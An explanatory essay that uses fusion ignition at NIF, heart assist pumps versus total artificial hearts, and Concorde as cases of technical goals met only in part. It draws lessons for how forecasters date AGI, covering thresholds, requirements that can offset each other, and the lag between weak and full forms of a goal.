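# Partial substitutes for long-deferred technical goals, and what they imply for dating AGI

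## How a technical goal can be met in part

Engineers sometimes achieve only part of a technical goal, and the rest remains unachieved for a long time. Pumps that assist a failing heart became routine treatment, while a permanent artificial heart did not. Concorde carried paying passengers faster than sound without making supersonic travel common. People used both technologies, but each was less than its proponents had first described.

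Artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be arriving in the same way. The term roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Existing systems are far above human level at some of those tasks and below it at others, so forecasters already have a capable but incomplete version of AGI to study. They can use a reference class, a set of past cases that serves as a guide to a new one. They can also pose a forecasting question, such as whether an AI system will pass a named test before a given year, and attach resolution criteria, the written conditions that settle the answer. They still have to decide what date to put on the full goal when partial versions are already in use, and how much they can infer from those versions about the remaining wait.

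### Requirements and shortfalls

A full goal is the achievement as its proponents first described it, and is easiest to treat as a list of requirements. In an invented example, the goal is a machine that replaces fruit pickers. It has to pick every crop on the farm, keep working through the season, run without an operator, cost no more than the pickers did, and exist in large enough numbers to bring in the harvest. A weak form of a goal is a working version that meets some but not all of its requirements.

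A fruit-picking machine can fall short of the goal in five ways. Its scope may be narrower, so that it picks apples well but bruises peaches. It may work for a shorter time, perhaps an afternoon, before it breaks down. It may need more human help, which is easy to miss in a filmed demonstration if the operator is out of shot. It may do the whole job but cost more than human pickers. Or it may work only at a smaller scale, as one prototype in one orchard.

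Developers can often reduce one shortfall by accepting another. For example, adding a human operator to a harvesting machine lets it handle more crops but raises the cost, while restricting it to apples may remove the need for the operator. So the claim that a system "works" means little unless readers know which requirement its developers relaxed.

A weak form of the picker can improve towards the full goal as its makers adapt it to handle peaches and lower its price. Suppose the grower plants dwarf trees instead, so that people can pick from the ground at twice the speed. The trees are a partial substitute, meaning something people use in place of the full goal. They may be an excellent investment, but improving them will never produce a picking machine. Weak forms also become partial substitutes once people rely on them, so sales figures won't show whether a product is progressing towards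 the full goal. A better test is whether the work going into it also helps meet the goal's remaining requirements.

### Dates belong to thresholds

A threshold is the stated level of performance that counts as success, and an arrival date is the date someone first reaches it. One goal can have several thresholds, and therefore several arrival dates. The lag is the time between the arrival of a weak form of the goal and the arrival of the full goal. If the full goal has not yet arrived, only the lag's minimum length is known, and statisticians call the case censored.

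If a goal needs every one of its requirements, its arrival date is the latest date on the list:

T(full goal) = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

If a fruit-picking machine must meet five requirements, and it meets four in 2030 and the fifth in 2045, the full goal is met in 2045. Meeting the first four by 2028 instead would not change that date. Fast progress is therefore good evidence about when the full goal will be met only if it bears on the slowest requirement, which may well be one that nobody is reporting on.

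The same rule affects probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five requirements an 80 percent chance of being in place by some year. If the five are independent, the chance of having them all is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. If a single advance would deliver all five, the chance is 80 percent. Two forecasters who agree about every requirement can therefore differ by more than a factor of two on the chance of reaching the goal, because they disagree about how the requirements are linked.

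### Fusion ignition

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, does this with 192 laser beams. The laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) explains that the beams heat the inner walls of a small metal cylinder, the walls give off X-rays, and the X-rays blast away the surface of a two-millimetre capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The rest of the capsule implodes. If the centre gets hot and dense enough, the first reactions heat the colder fuel around them and a burn spreads outward.

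Physicists have used the word "ignition" for several different states of such a capsule. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, note that a National Academies review dealt with the confusion in 1997 by defining ignition as more fusion energy out than laser energy in. On 8 August 2021 NIF produced a burn that spread through the fuel, which satisfies a common physical definition, but the yield was only about 70 percent of what the National Academies' definition requires, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022). NIF met that definition on 5 December 2022. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, give both dates, sixteen months apart, each with its own definition.

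Forecasts of ignition had been first too optimistic and then too pessimistic. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that the method's inventor, John Nuckolls, had predicted a need for about 1,000 joules of laser energy, but it took two million. NIF's first campaign, which began in 2009, produced a few kilojoules where its designers expected megajoules (Atzeni and Callahan, 2024, *Harnessing Energy from Laser Fusion*). By 2015 expectations had fallen so far that a review by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that funds NIF, found it unclear whether the facility could reach ignition. It did so seven years later (Thomas, 2022, *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal*).

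Thomas reports that in the December 2022 shot, the lasers drew about 300 megajoules (MJ) of electricity and delivered 2.05 MJ of light, and the fuel released 3.15 MJ. Gain is energy out divided by energy in, so its value depends on whether "energy in" means the light or the electricity.

The gain was 3.15 / 2.05, or 1.54, at the target, where the laser light arrives, and 3.15 / 300, or about 0.01, at the wall plug. A tighter boundary than the National Academies used would count only the energy the fuel absorbs. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that in this type of experiment the fuel typically absorbs only 0.9 percent of the laser energy, here about 0.018 MJ, which puts the gain of the fuel itself near 170. A stricter measure than wall-plug gain would count only electricity as output. NIF has no turbine, but an ordinary steam turbine that converted 40 percent of the heat, including the heat from the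 spent laser light, would have returned about 2.1 MJ, or 0.7 percent of the electricity drawn.

NIF's record shot, on 7 April 2025, produced 8.6 MJ of fusion energy from 2.08 MJ of laser light (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). The table uses the same calculation for both shots, on the assumption that NIF still drew 300 MJ from the grid for the record shot.

| Boundary | Energy in | Gain, December 2022 | Gain, April 2025 |
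|---|---|---|---|
| Energy absorbed by the fuel | about 0.02 MJ | about 170 | about 460 |
| Laser light on the target | 2.05 and 2.08 MJ | 1.54 | 4.13 |
| Electricity from the grid | about 300 MJ | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| Electricity from the grid, counting only electricity returned | about 300 MJ | 0.007 | 0.014 |

The grid figure is approximate. Physics World's *National Ignition Facility's ignition milestone sparks fresh push for laser fusion* gives around 400 MJ, which would lower the last two rows of the table by a quarter. With either figure, "fusion has passed breakeven" is true by the measure in the second row and far from true by the measure in the third. Wurzel and Hsu reserve the phrase "Kitty Hawk moment", after the site of the Wright brothers' first powered flight, for a wall-plug gain of 1. Using the 300 MJ figure, the record shot fell short of that by a factor of about 35.

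### What a power station would need

Even a wall-plug gain of 1 would leave nothing to sell. Atzeni and Callahan start from the economics: a station can afford to send at most about a quarter of its electricity back to its own laser. With a turbine that converts 40 percent of the heat, each unit of fusion energy then supplies 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 units of electricity for the next shot. A laser with efficiency η needs 1/η units of electricity for each unit of light, and that light releases G units of fusion energy, where G is the target gain. The station can keep itself running if 0.1 × G is at least 1/η, or

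G × η ≥ 10

NIF's laser turns about 0.7 percent of its electricity into light on the target. Multiplying that by the record gain of 4.13 gives 0.029, which is roughly 350 times too low. A laser with 10 percent efficiency would raise the product by a factor of about 15, and a target gain of 100 would raise it by the remaining factor of 24.

The formula sets a requirement for the product of gain and efficiency, not for either one alone, which complicates the rule about the latest date. Riccardo Betti of the University of Rochester told Physics World that modern lasers could reach efficiencies as high as 20 percent. At that efficiency, a gain of 50 would satisfy the formula, just as a gain of 100 would at 10 percent. When a forecaster lists requirements, it's worth checking which ones can compensate for each other, since treating them as separate makes the goal look further off than it is.

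Other items can't be traded away like this. A commercial station would have to ignite a few targets every second. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) gives a rate of ten a second for common designs, and reports that NIF had achieved ignition 11 times in all by June 2026. Atzeni and Callahan estimate that a station would use up to a million targets a day, but technicians now make them by hand and inspect each one. The station would also have to breed its own tritium from lithium, because tritium exists in nature only in trace amounts.

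NIF falls short as a power source in all five ways. It produces heat but no electricity, in bursts that last less than a nanosecond, from targets that skilled people prepare one at a time. The facility cost about $3.5 billion, and its best shot released 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy, about what an electric oven uses in an hour.

It is less clear that NIF is leading to a power station at all. Its main purpose is to supply data for maintaining US nuclear warheads without test explosions, and for that purpose ignition was much closer to the full goal. The planned improvements serve the same purpose. In April 2026 NNSA (2026) announced that it had approved an upgrade to raise the laser's energy. In *National Ignition Facility Update*, the facility's director, Brunton (2026), expects the upgrade to begin operating in 2032 if it is funded, with yields above 30 MJ from 2.6 MJ of light. The yield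 would more than triple, which would be an excellent result for weapons research. But if the laser stayed as inefficient as it is now, a 30 MJ shot would draw some 380 MJ from the grid, for a wall-plug gain of about 0.08, and the rate of fire would be no higher.

Those have to come from different machines. Atzeni and Callahan, who both work for a laser-fusion company, think efficient lasers that are large enough are conceivable within 10 to 15 years of their 2024 article. Many private firms have left the laser route. Wurzel and Hsu observe that most have chosen approaches with weaker results so far on temperature and confinement, because they expect the economics and public acceptance to be easier. A fusion power station may therefore come from a different approach than the one that first reached the physics threshold.

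Current target dates for fusion refer to different thresholds. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a US company that confines its fuel with magnets, hopes to switch on its test machine in 2027, two years later than first planned, and soon afterwards to pass the target-level breakeven that NIF reached in 2022. Pacific Fusion broke ground in August 2026 on a plant that should, by 2030, produce more energy than the whole facility consumes, according to Heatmap News' *Pacific Fusion Just Broke Ground on a $1 Billion Test Reactor* (2026). ITER, the international project in France, plans to start running on deuterium and tritium in 2039 and will never generate electricity. Banks (2026) reports in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* that about 70 percent of fusion firms expect private fusion to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, though these firms have investors to convince.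 In the week after NIF's 2022 shot, Budil estimated that a few decades of research could put engineers in a position to build a laser fusion plant. The lag since that shot has so far lasted four years.

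## Heart pumps that assist instead of replace

NIF's ignition has not yet benefited electricity users. The search for an artificial heart is also unfinished, but it produced a simpler pump that helps the natural heart, and surgeons have implanted such pumps in tens of thousands of patients.

In 1964 the surgeon Michael DeBakey persuaded US President Lyndon Johnson to fund a self-contained artificial heart, in the hope of having one before the first moon landing. According to Harding's *In Search of the Impossible Machine, the Artificial Heart*, the device was meant to replace the patient's own heart for the rest of their life.

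### Why assisting is easier

The right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs, and the left side pumps it to the rest of the body. A left ventricular assist device (LVAD) helps only the left side, and the natural heart stays in place. *Long-Term Use of a Left Ventricular Assist Device for End-Stage Heart Failure* (Rose, Gelijns and colleagues, 2001) describes an early model. A tube carries blood from the tip of the left ventricle, the chamber that supplies the body, to a pump in the patient's abdomen. The pump pushes the blood into the aorta, the body's main artery. A cable called the drive line runs out through the skin to a controller and batteries that the patient wears.

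A total artificial heart replaces both ventricles, so its designers have to match the flow on the two sides very closely. Harding points out that at 100,000 beats a day, a difference of one teaspoon per beat would put 500 litres of blood in the wrong place daily. The natural heart continually corrects such differences, and an LVAD leaves it in place to keep doing so.

Wear is another difficulty. A heart beating 100 times a minute completes more than 50 million cycles a year, as Bagley (2026) notes in *With "Real Momentum," Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter*. A machine that imitates it has to flex its membranes and close its valves just as often. Early LVADs had these parts too, but a breakdown was less dangerous. A total artificial heart leaves the patient with no backup if it stops, while an LVAD patient still has a weak heart that may keep blood moving until surgeons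 can replace the pump.

### From bridge to permanent treatment

Doctors first used LVADs as a "bridge to transplant", to keep patients alive until a donor heart was available. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved air-driven pumps for this purpose in 1994 and self-contained electric ones in 1998. But the pumps did not increase the supply of donor hearts, and Alnajar and Frazier (2019) conclude in *The State of Artificial Heart Therapy* that the early ones ultimately only lengthened the waiting list. Pumps could help more people than there were donor hearts only if they were good enough to keep for life.

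Rose and colleagues tested that use in a trial called REMATCH, which ran at 20 transplant centres from 1998 to 2001. They enrolled 129 people with end-stage heart failure who were ineligible for a transplant, most often because of their age. They randomly assigned 68 to receive a pulsing pump called the HeartMate and 61 to receive the best available drug treatment. After a year, 52 percent of the pump group were alive, compared with 25 percent of the drug group. Median survival was 408 days with the pump and 150 without it. After two years, 23 percent of the pump group and 8 percent of the drug group were alive, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small trial.

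Infection and mechanical failure limited the benefit. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, killed 17 of the 41 pump patients who died, and device failure killed seven. No pump system had failed by 12 months, but the probability of failure by 24 months was 35 percent. Surgeons replaced the pump in ten patients.

Engineers made the next pumps more durable by no longer imitating the heartbeat. In a continuous-flow pump, a spinning rotor drives the blood in a steady stream, so there are no membranes to tear, and the patient may have no pulse. Many specialists expected this to fail because the rotor needed a bearing that could run in the bloodstream without lubricant, and high speeds seemed likely to destroy blood cells. Alnajar and Frazier, whose institute did much of the early work, recount that one experimental pump ran at 25,000 revolutions per minute without damaging the blood,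 and that another ran on bearings washed by the blood itself.

The HeartMate II was a pump of this type. In *Advanced heart failure treated with continuous-flow left ventricular assist device*, Slaughter, Rogers and colleagues (2009) report giving it to 134 patients ineligible for a transplant and an older pulsing pump to 66 others. The manufacturer, Thoratec, reported survival with the new pump of 68 percent after one year and 58 percent after two. Survival among later patients with the same pump was six percentage points higher at both dates, so hospitals were probably getting better at using it or at choosing who should have it. The FDA approved the HeartMate II as a bridge in 2008 and as permanent treatment in 2010, according to *Ventricular Assist Devices*.

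Its successor, the HeartMate 3, holds the rotor in a magnetic field so that it touches nothing. A trial sponsored by the manufacturer, MOMENTUM 3, randomly assigned 1,028 patients to the HeartMate 3 or the HeartMate II. Some were waiting for a transplant and others needed a permanent pump, according to NEJM Journal Watch. *Five-Year Outcomes in Patients With Fully Magnetically Levitated vs Axial-Flow … Devices* (Mehra, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) reports that 58.4 percent of the HeartMate 3 group survived five years, against 43.7 percent of the HeartMate II group. It also reports that 54.0 percent of the HeartMate 3 group received a transplant, recovered or remained on the pump without a disabling stroke or an operation to replace it, against 29.7 percent of the HeartMate II group. The American College of Cardiology's *MOMENTUM 3 5 Year Outcomes* (2022) attributes the survival gain to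 fewer deaths from strokes, bleeding and clots in the pump.

Results outside trials are similar. *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons Intermacs 2025 Annual Report* (Nayak, Cascino and colleagues, 2026) draws on the US registry of implanted heart pumps, which includes 28,029 continuous-flow LVADs from 2015 to 2024. Among patients with a magnetically levitated pump, 85.9 percent were alive after one year, 60.2 percent after five and 51.8 percent after seven.

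| Study | Treatment | Alive at 1 year | At 2 years | At 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMATCH, 2001 | Drugs | 25% | 8% | – |
| REMATCH, 2001 | Pulsing HeartMate | 52% | 23% | – |
| HeartMate II trial, 2009 | HeartMate II | 68% | 58% | – |
| MOMENTUM 3, 2022 | HeartMate II | – | – | 43.7% |
| MOMENTUM 3, 2022 | HeartMate 3 | – | – | 58.4% |
| US registry, 2026 | Magnetically levitated pumps | 85.9% | – | 60.2% |

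The table exaggerates the gains from better pumps if read from top to bottom, because REMATCH enrolled only people too old or too ill for a transplant, while the registry also includes healthier people who were waiting for one. The comparison within MOMENTUM 3 is more reliable because the trial assigned pumps at random. It suggests that the HeartMate 3 added about 15 percentage points to five-year survival, although follow-up data covered only 477 of the 536 patients still on a pump after two years.

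Infection has proved much harder to reduce than wear. The newer, magnetically levitated pumps still need a cable through the skin. According to *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons Intermacs 2023 Annual Report* (2024), 61 percent of patients with these pumps went five years without a device infection, compared with 64 percent of patients who received other pumps in the same period. The difference was not statistically significant.

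### Far fewer patients than expected

After REMATCH, Stern (2002) reported in Columbia University's magazine that the pump could extend the lives of as many as 100,000 people a year. In 2022, the US registry recorded 2,517 new LVADs, and Nayak and colleagues describe volumes since then as stagnant. They think doctors are too cautious about referring patients, since even among those aged 65 and over, 51.1 percent survive five years with a pump. LVADs became a routine treatment but remained uncommon, so a forecaster who correctly predicted patients' survival rates could still have been wrong about the number of pumps implanted by a factor of 40.

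Total artificial hearts are much rarer. According to registry figures summarised by CTSNet, a website for heart and chest surgeons, 25,145 patients received a long-term device between mid-2006 and the end of 2017. Of these, 18,539 had a continuous-flow LVAD alone and 339 (1.3 percent, or about 30 a year) had a total artificial heart.

### Total artificial hearts in 2026

The most widely used artificial heart, SynCardia, descends from the Jarvik hearts of the 1980s. It still pulses, driven by compressed air from two hoses that pass through the chest wall. The FDA approved it as a bridge to transplant in 2004. Bagley reports that in the device's main study, 79 percent of recipients survived to a transplant, compared with 46 percent of a control group.

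Patients with the SynCardia artificial heart long had to stay near the machine that drove it. The trade publication DAIC reported that one man spent more than 600 days in hospital attached to a 418-pound driver before doctors sent him home in May 2010 with a portable one in a backpack. SynCardia's parent company, Picard Medical (2026), announced that a 29-year-old had received a donor heart on 24 February 2026 after 1,636 days on the device. The company reports more than 2,100 implants worldwide, with the longest period of support lasting over eight years. Such long support is exceptional, and Bagley puts the average in months. A forecaster who saw only the records might conclude that the durability problem was nearly solved.

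SynCardia is also working on a version without an external driver, called Emperor. The company completed the first implantations in living bodies in February 2026, according to MedTech Spectrum's *SynCardia Completes First In Vivo Implantations of Next-Generation Emperor Total Artificial Heart* (2026).

BiVACOR, a newer device, has one moving part, a magnetically levitated disc with vanes on both faces that pumps blood to the lungs from one side and to the body from the other. The first patient received it in Houston on 9 July 2024 and lived on it for eight days before his transplant. Four more Americans followed, and all five reached a transplant. The next recipient, in Sydney, was the first to leave hospital with the device and received a donor heart after 105 days (Monash University's *Australia's first durable total artificial heart implant announced as a success*). Two later Australian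 patients died of bleeding inside the skull several weeks after their operations. An independent review judged that the device was not to blame and pointed to how doctors had managed blood pressure and anti-clotting drugs. But every patient with an artificial heart needs that kind of management, so the deaths are still relevant to estimates of how the device would perform in ordinary use.

The FDA has agreed to 15 more US patients, but as of March 2026 they had not yet received their devices. William Cohn, BiVACOR's chief medical officer, told Bagley that the company aims to build a permanent heart that might be better than a transplant. Nobody has tested the device as a permanent heart. Its rotor touches nothing, which is a good reason to expect it to last, but a trial in which patients keep the device for weeks or months can't show that it will run for ten years.

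The French company Carmat obtained European approval for its heart, Aeson, in December 2020, again as a bridge. It began sales in 2021 and suspended them within months over a quality problem. In mid-2025 it filed for insolvency after failing to raise the 35 million euros it needed for another year, according to MedTech Dive. Carmat announced that on 1 December 2025 a court approved the sale of the business to a new company, which is continuing the work. Surgeons have implanted the device in 122 patients in about 12 countries (Euronews' *French heart surgeon Alain Carpentier, creator of Carmat artificial heart, dies* (2026)).

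### Halfway technology

Some critics thought the whole project was a mistake. The physician and essayist Lewis Thomas used the term "halfway technology" for treatment that makes up for the damage a disease has done without stopping the disease. An iron lung, which breathes for a paralysed polio patient, is an example, unlike the polio vaccine, which prevents the disease. Thomas thought halfway technologies tend to be expensive and complicated, and that doctors resort to them when they do not understand a disease well enough to prevent or cure it.

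In early 1973 Thomas applied this reasoning to the artificial heart. Dixon's *Have a heart* quotes his argument that spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the device made sense only if heart disease was an insoluble biological problem. Doctors would wait for the disease to destroy the organ, then install what Thomas called an "essentially hideous engine". Dixon agreed, and added that an effective way to prevent or treat atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, would make the mechanical heart worthless overnight.

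Thomas's category, halfway technology, covers treatments that do not control the disease, whereas a weak form is a device that falls short of what its proponents described. An artificial heart that met every requirement of 1964 would still have been halfway technology to Thomas. An LVAD is both halfway technology and a weak form, because it neither controls the disease nor meets those requirements.

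The pumps have still given patients years of life while they waited for something better. Three-quarters of the REMATCH patients on drugs alone died within a year. Median survival with a HeartMate 3 is more than five years. Research into prevention can't help someone who is already dying of heart failure. Prevention has not made the pumps obsolete in the half-century since Thomas wrote, and Bagley reports that 6.7 million American adults now live with heart failure.

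This doesn't settle Thomas's argument about where research funds would do most good, because nobody knows what the same sums would have achieved if spent on prevention. He was also criticising the total replacement, at that time a nuclear-powered one, which Dixon wondered might prove "a mirage". The sceptics have been largely right about total replacement so far. The years gained came mostly from pumps that assist the heart, which they were not discussing.

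### Competition for money and patients

Assist pumps (LVADs) drew money away from total artificial hearts. Alnajar and Frazier write that funders turned to LVADs because total hearts were too large and lasted only one and a half to two years. By this account, total hearts already had problems when the funding shifted. Investment in LVADs has continued, and a Chinese pump, BrioVAD, is now in US trials (Chik (2026), in *How a 'Chinese heart' could get US blood pumping despite biotech decoupling*).

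The money also paid for knowledge that designers of total hearts needed. Cohn, Frazier and their collaborators reasoned that if a continuous-flow pump could support one side of the heart for years, two might replace both. Over about eight and a half years they implanted pairs of such pumps in 68 large animals, Bagley reports. Only 30 survived for more than a week, but the experiments showed that balancing the two sides was easier than the researchers had feared. When more blood arrives at a continuous-flow pump, the higher inlet pressure makes it move more blood at the same speed, so much of the correction happens automatically. Small clots from the veins were a bigger problem, because they could jam the pump on the right side. BiVACOR's designers therefore left room for clots to pass, and they used magnetic levitation, as the HeartMate 3 does.

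Continuous flow may also help to remove the cable. BiVACOR needs roughly one watt for each litre of blood it pumps per minute, or about eight watts at the eight litres a minute that Harding gives as the specification for a total artificial heart. That is low enough for engineers to consider sending the power through intact skin by induction, as a wireless charger does, although BiVACOR's current version still has a cable.

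An LVAD is a different device from an artificial heart, just as the grower's dwarf trees were different from a picking machine and could never become one. But work on LVADs helped with durability, which the designers of pulsing hearts had been unable to achieve. More money for pulsing hearts in the 1990s would probably have bought better membranes and valves, which would still have worn out. I think assist pumps brought a permanent artificial heart closer, though the evidence for this is one promising design that no patient has yet kept for long.

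A good substitute reduces demand for the original goal, and doctors turn to a total artificial heart mainly when a left ventricular assist device (LVAD) won't do. According to Picard Medical, SynCardia's artificial heart is approved for patients with irreversible failure of both ventricles whom an LVAD alone cannot support. BiVACOR's first US trial enrolled people with failure of both ventricles, or with a single working ventricle, for whom doctors do not recommend an LVAD (Texas Heart Institute (2024)).

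An LVAD doesn't help a failing right ventricle, and the blood it pumps has to pass through the right side first. Surgeons can add a second pump there, but the results are poor. In registry data from 2006 to 2017, one-year survival was 83 percent for patients with an LVAD alone and 58 percent for the 667 who also had a pump on the right. Five-year survival was 46 and 28 percent. The patients with two pumps were probably sicker to begin with, which would explain some of the difference.

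These 667 people and the 339 with total artificial hearts made up 4 percent of the registry. The true need is larger, since doctors may never offer a device to patients who are likely to do badly on it. Still, a company that sells total artificial hearts has few customers, and they are among the sickest patients, which makes trials slow and investors hard to find. This may have contributed to Carmat's insolvency, but the company's quality problems are at least as good an explanation.

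### Dates for the artificial heart

The earliest defensible date for the arrival of the artificial heart is April 1969, when the surgeon Denton Cooley implanted one in a patient in Houston. It worked for 64 hours, until a donor heart replaced it, and the patient died 32 hours later. If that operation counts as the weak form of the goal, the full goal has still not been reached 57 years later. The rows for 2001 and 2010 in the table below include assist pumps, so they count only if the machine does not have to replace the heart.

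| Date | Event | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| April 1969 | Cooley's patient lives for 64 hours on an implanted device | A machine takes over from a human heart for a short time |
| November 2001 | Rose and colleagues publish REMATCH | A heart pump prolongs the lives of people who cannot have a transplant |
| October 2004 | The FDA approves SynCardia | A regulator accepts a total artificial heart as a bridge to transplant |
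| 2010 | The FDA approves the HeartMate II for permanent use | A continuous-flow assist pump becomes an approved permanent treatment |
| Not reached by December 2026 | – | A total artificial heart is a routine permanent alternative to a transplant |
| Not reached by December 2026 | – | A self-contained replacement lasts for the rest of the patient's life, as in the aim of 1964 |

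## Supersonic passenger flight on a few routes

Heart pumps have stayed in use since regulators first approved them. Supersonic airliners carried paying passengers for 27 years, but none has done so since October 2003.

### What planners expected

In the 1960s, airlines and manufacturers expected supersonic jets to become the normal way to travel long distances. According to FlightGlobal, forecasts presented at a 1967 airline industry conference put the market at 1,250 supersonic aircraft between 1972 and 1978. The British Aircraft Corporation, which was developing Concorde with a French partner, expected to sell at least 250. Boeing thought its large subsonic jet, the 747, would soon lose its passengers to supersonic aircraft, so it made the cabin wide enough to carry two shipping containers side by side. Joe Sutter, who led the 747's engineers, had trouble getting colleagues to work on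 an aircraft that seemed to have little future.

These forecasts extended a trend. Air travellers had consistently moved to faster aircraft since the start of commercial aviation, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. But the first jets were generally cheaper to run per seat than the propeller aircraft they replaced, so the trend couldn't show whether passengers would pay extra for speed.

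Governments also cared about prestige and jobs. According to Horwitch, Najeeb Halaby, head of the Federal Aviation Agency (later the Federal Aviation Administration), warned President John F. Kennedy that the United States could lose 50,000 jobs if Concorde succeeded, and that a US president might one day have to fly in a foreign aircraft.

Kennedy announced an American supersonic transport (SST) in June 1963. *The Supersonic Transport* (2019) lists the design targets he sent to Congress, which define the full goal unusually precisely. The aircraft would cruise at more than 2.2 times the speed of sound, have a range of 4,000 miles and use existing airports. It would be no noisier at take-off than the jets of the day and cost about as much to operate. Its sonic boom would stay below a stated pressure. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the proposal's market estimates, had concluded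 that "there is no economic justification for an SST program".

Despite that verdict, US manufacturers foresaw $40 billion in sales, according to a 1967 broadcast reproduced in *U.S. Seeks to Enter the Supersonic Transport Business* (2017). When Concorde first flew, in March 1969, 16 airlines held 74 options, which reserved aircraft without committing the airlines to buy them.

### Twenty-seven years of service

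Concorde first exceeded the speed of sound in October 1969. British Airways and Air France began scheduled flights on 21 January 1976, from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro. Flights to Washington began that May, and flights to New York in 1977. The aircraft seated about 100 passengers and crossed the Atlantic in just under three and a half hours, less than half the usual time.

Almost all the airlines' options to buy Concorde lapsed. The manufacturers built 20 aircraft, of which 14 entered airline service, seven with British Airways and seven with Air France. They flew mostly on transatlantic routes. British Airways eventually made a profit by selling Concorde as a super-premium service, but that profit excluded development costs. In 1962 the British and French governments expected to spend £70 million on development, but by 1976 the cost had reached between £1.5 billion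 and £2.1 billion. Selling 14 aircraft at the 1977 unit cost of £23 million would have brought in about £320 million.

In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Commercial flights resumed in November 2001, during the slump in air travel that followed the September 11 attacks. Air France and British Airways retired the aircraft in 2003, citing low passenger numbers and rising maintenance costs.

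The Soviet Tu-144 first flew two months before Concorde, but its passenger service was much shorter. Aeroflot began carrying passengers on it in November 1977. In May 1978 a newer version caught fire on a test flight and crash-landed near Moscow, killing two flight engineers, and the authorities banned passenger flights. The aircraft remained in commercial use without passengers until 1983.

Forecasters continued to expect a large market. Around 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, written for the US Congress, estimated that a successor to Concorde could sell about 400 aircraft between 1990 and 2010, assuming someone could build one that was economically viable and environmentally acceptable. Nobody did, so the demand estimate remains untested. In 2001, according to FlightGlobal, Gulfstream was predicting a market for up to 400 small supersonic business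 jets.

| Forecast | Aircraft expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Industry conference, 1967 | 1,250 between 1972 and 1978 | 14 Concordes in airline service; 16 Tu-144s built, including prototypes |
| British Aircraft Corporation, 1967 | At least 250 in the same period | 14 Concordes in airline service |
| Concorde advertisements, late 1960s | 350 by 1980 | 14 Concordes in airline service |
| Office of Technology Assessment, about 1980 | About 400 between 1990 and 2010, if viable | None |
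| Gulfstream, 2001 | Up to 400 business jets | None by December 2026 |

Forecasts of the engineering were much better than the manufacturer's sales forecast, which was too high by a factor of about 18. In the late 1950s Morien Morgan, who led the British government's study group, thought a transatlantic supersonic airliner could be in service by 1970. His date was six years too early.

### The sonic boom

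An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a shock wave, much like the bow wave of a motorboat. People on the ground hear a boom as the wave passes over them. The wave trails the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, so the boom reaches everyone in a strip tens of miles wide along its route.

Engineers measure a sonic boom by the extra air pressure it causes, in pounds per square foot (psf). Kennedy's proposal assumed that the public would accept 1 psf and probably react at 2, and it compared 2.5 to "close range thunder or explosion". The target was less than 1.5 psf in cruise and less than 2 during acceleration.

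In 1964 the FAA tested public tolerance of sonic booms by exposing Oklahoma City's 300,000 residents to eight a day for five months. The booms averaged 1.3 psf, within the target. At the end, 73 percent of residents polled felt they could learn to live with the booms. If the poll was representative, about 80,000 residents felt they could not. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for damage such as broken glass and plaster.

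The American design then became louder. Boeing had planned a wing that swung back in flight, but the machinery was too heavy. The FAA could have kept the original size and accepted worse economics, but it chose a larger aircraft with a stronger boom. One official told the *New York Times*, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The design weight rose from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, and the expected boom reached 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration.

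A larger supersonic aircraft spread its costs over more seats but also made a louder boom, so faster progress on either cost or noise could leave the full goal no closer. Designers couldn't make up for a shortfall in one with gains in the other, as a fusion engineer can make up for an inefficient laser with a higher target gain.

Congress ended the American project in 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over US land. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) attributes the ban to surveys showing public concern about noise. India and Malaysia also refused supersonic overflights, although some countries later relaxed their restrictions. When the US airline Braniff operated Concordes between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and 1980, it had to fly them below the speed of sound, where they had no advantage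 over an ordinary jet.

### Fuel, range and engine noise

With every seat full, Concorde achieved 15.8 passenger-miles per gallon of fuel. The Boeing 747 achieved 46.4, so Concorde burned 2.9 times as much fuel per passenger-mile, partly because a wing produces only about half as much lift for a given amount of drag at supersonic speeds.

Morgan's group knew this but argued that a faster aircraft makes more trips, so an airline needs fewer aircraft and fewer crew hours to carry the same number of people. The saving could pay for the extra fuel as long as fuel was a small part of the total cost.

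A rough calculation shows how small. Let f be the share of a 747's operating cost that goes on fuel. Suppose that all other costs depend on flying time and that Concorde halves that time. The cost of a Concorde seat, as a multiple of the cost of a 747 seat, is then

2.9f + 0.5(1 − f)

This equals 1 when f is about 0.21, so Concorde could match the 747's cost per seat if fuel made up about a fifth of the 747's costs. If the price of fuel then doubled, a Concorde seat would cost about a third more than a 747 seat. Even this understates Concorde's relative cost, because it spread the cost of its crew and airframe over far fewer seats.

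Most of the cancellations came before the oil crisis began in October 1973, so it can't have caused them, though it did make the fuel problem worse. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on 31 January 1973, and at least ten other airlines had cancelled theirs by the end of June.

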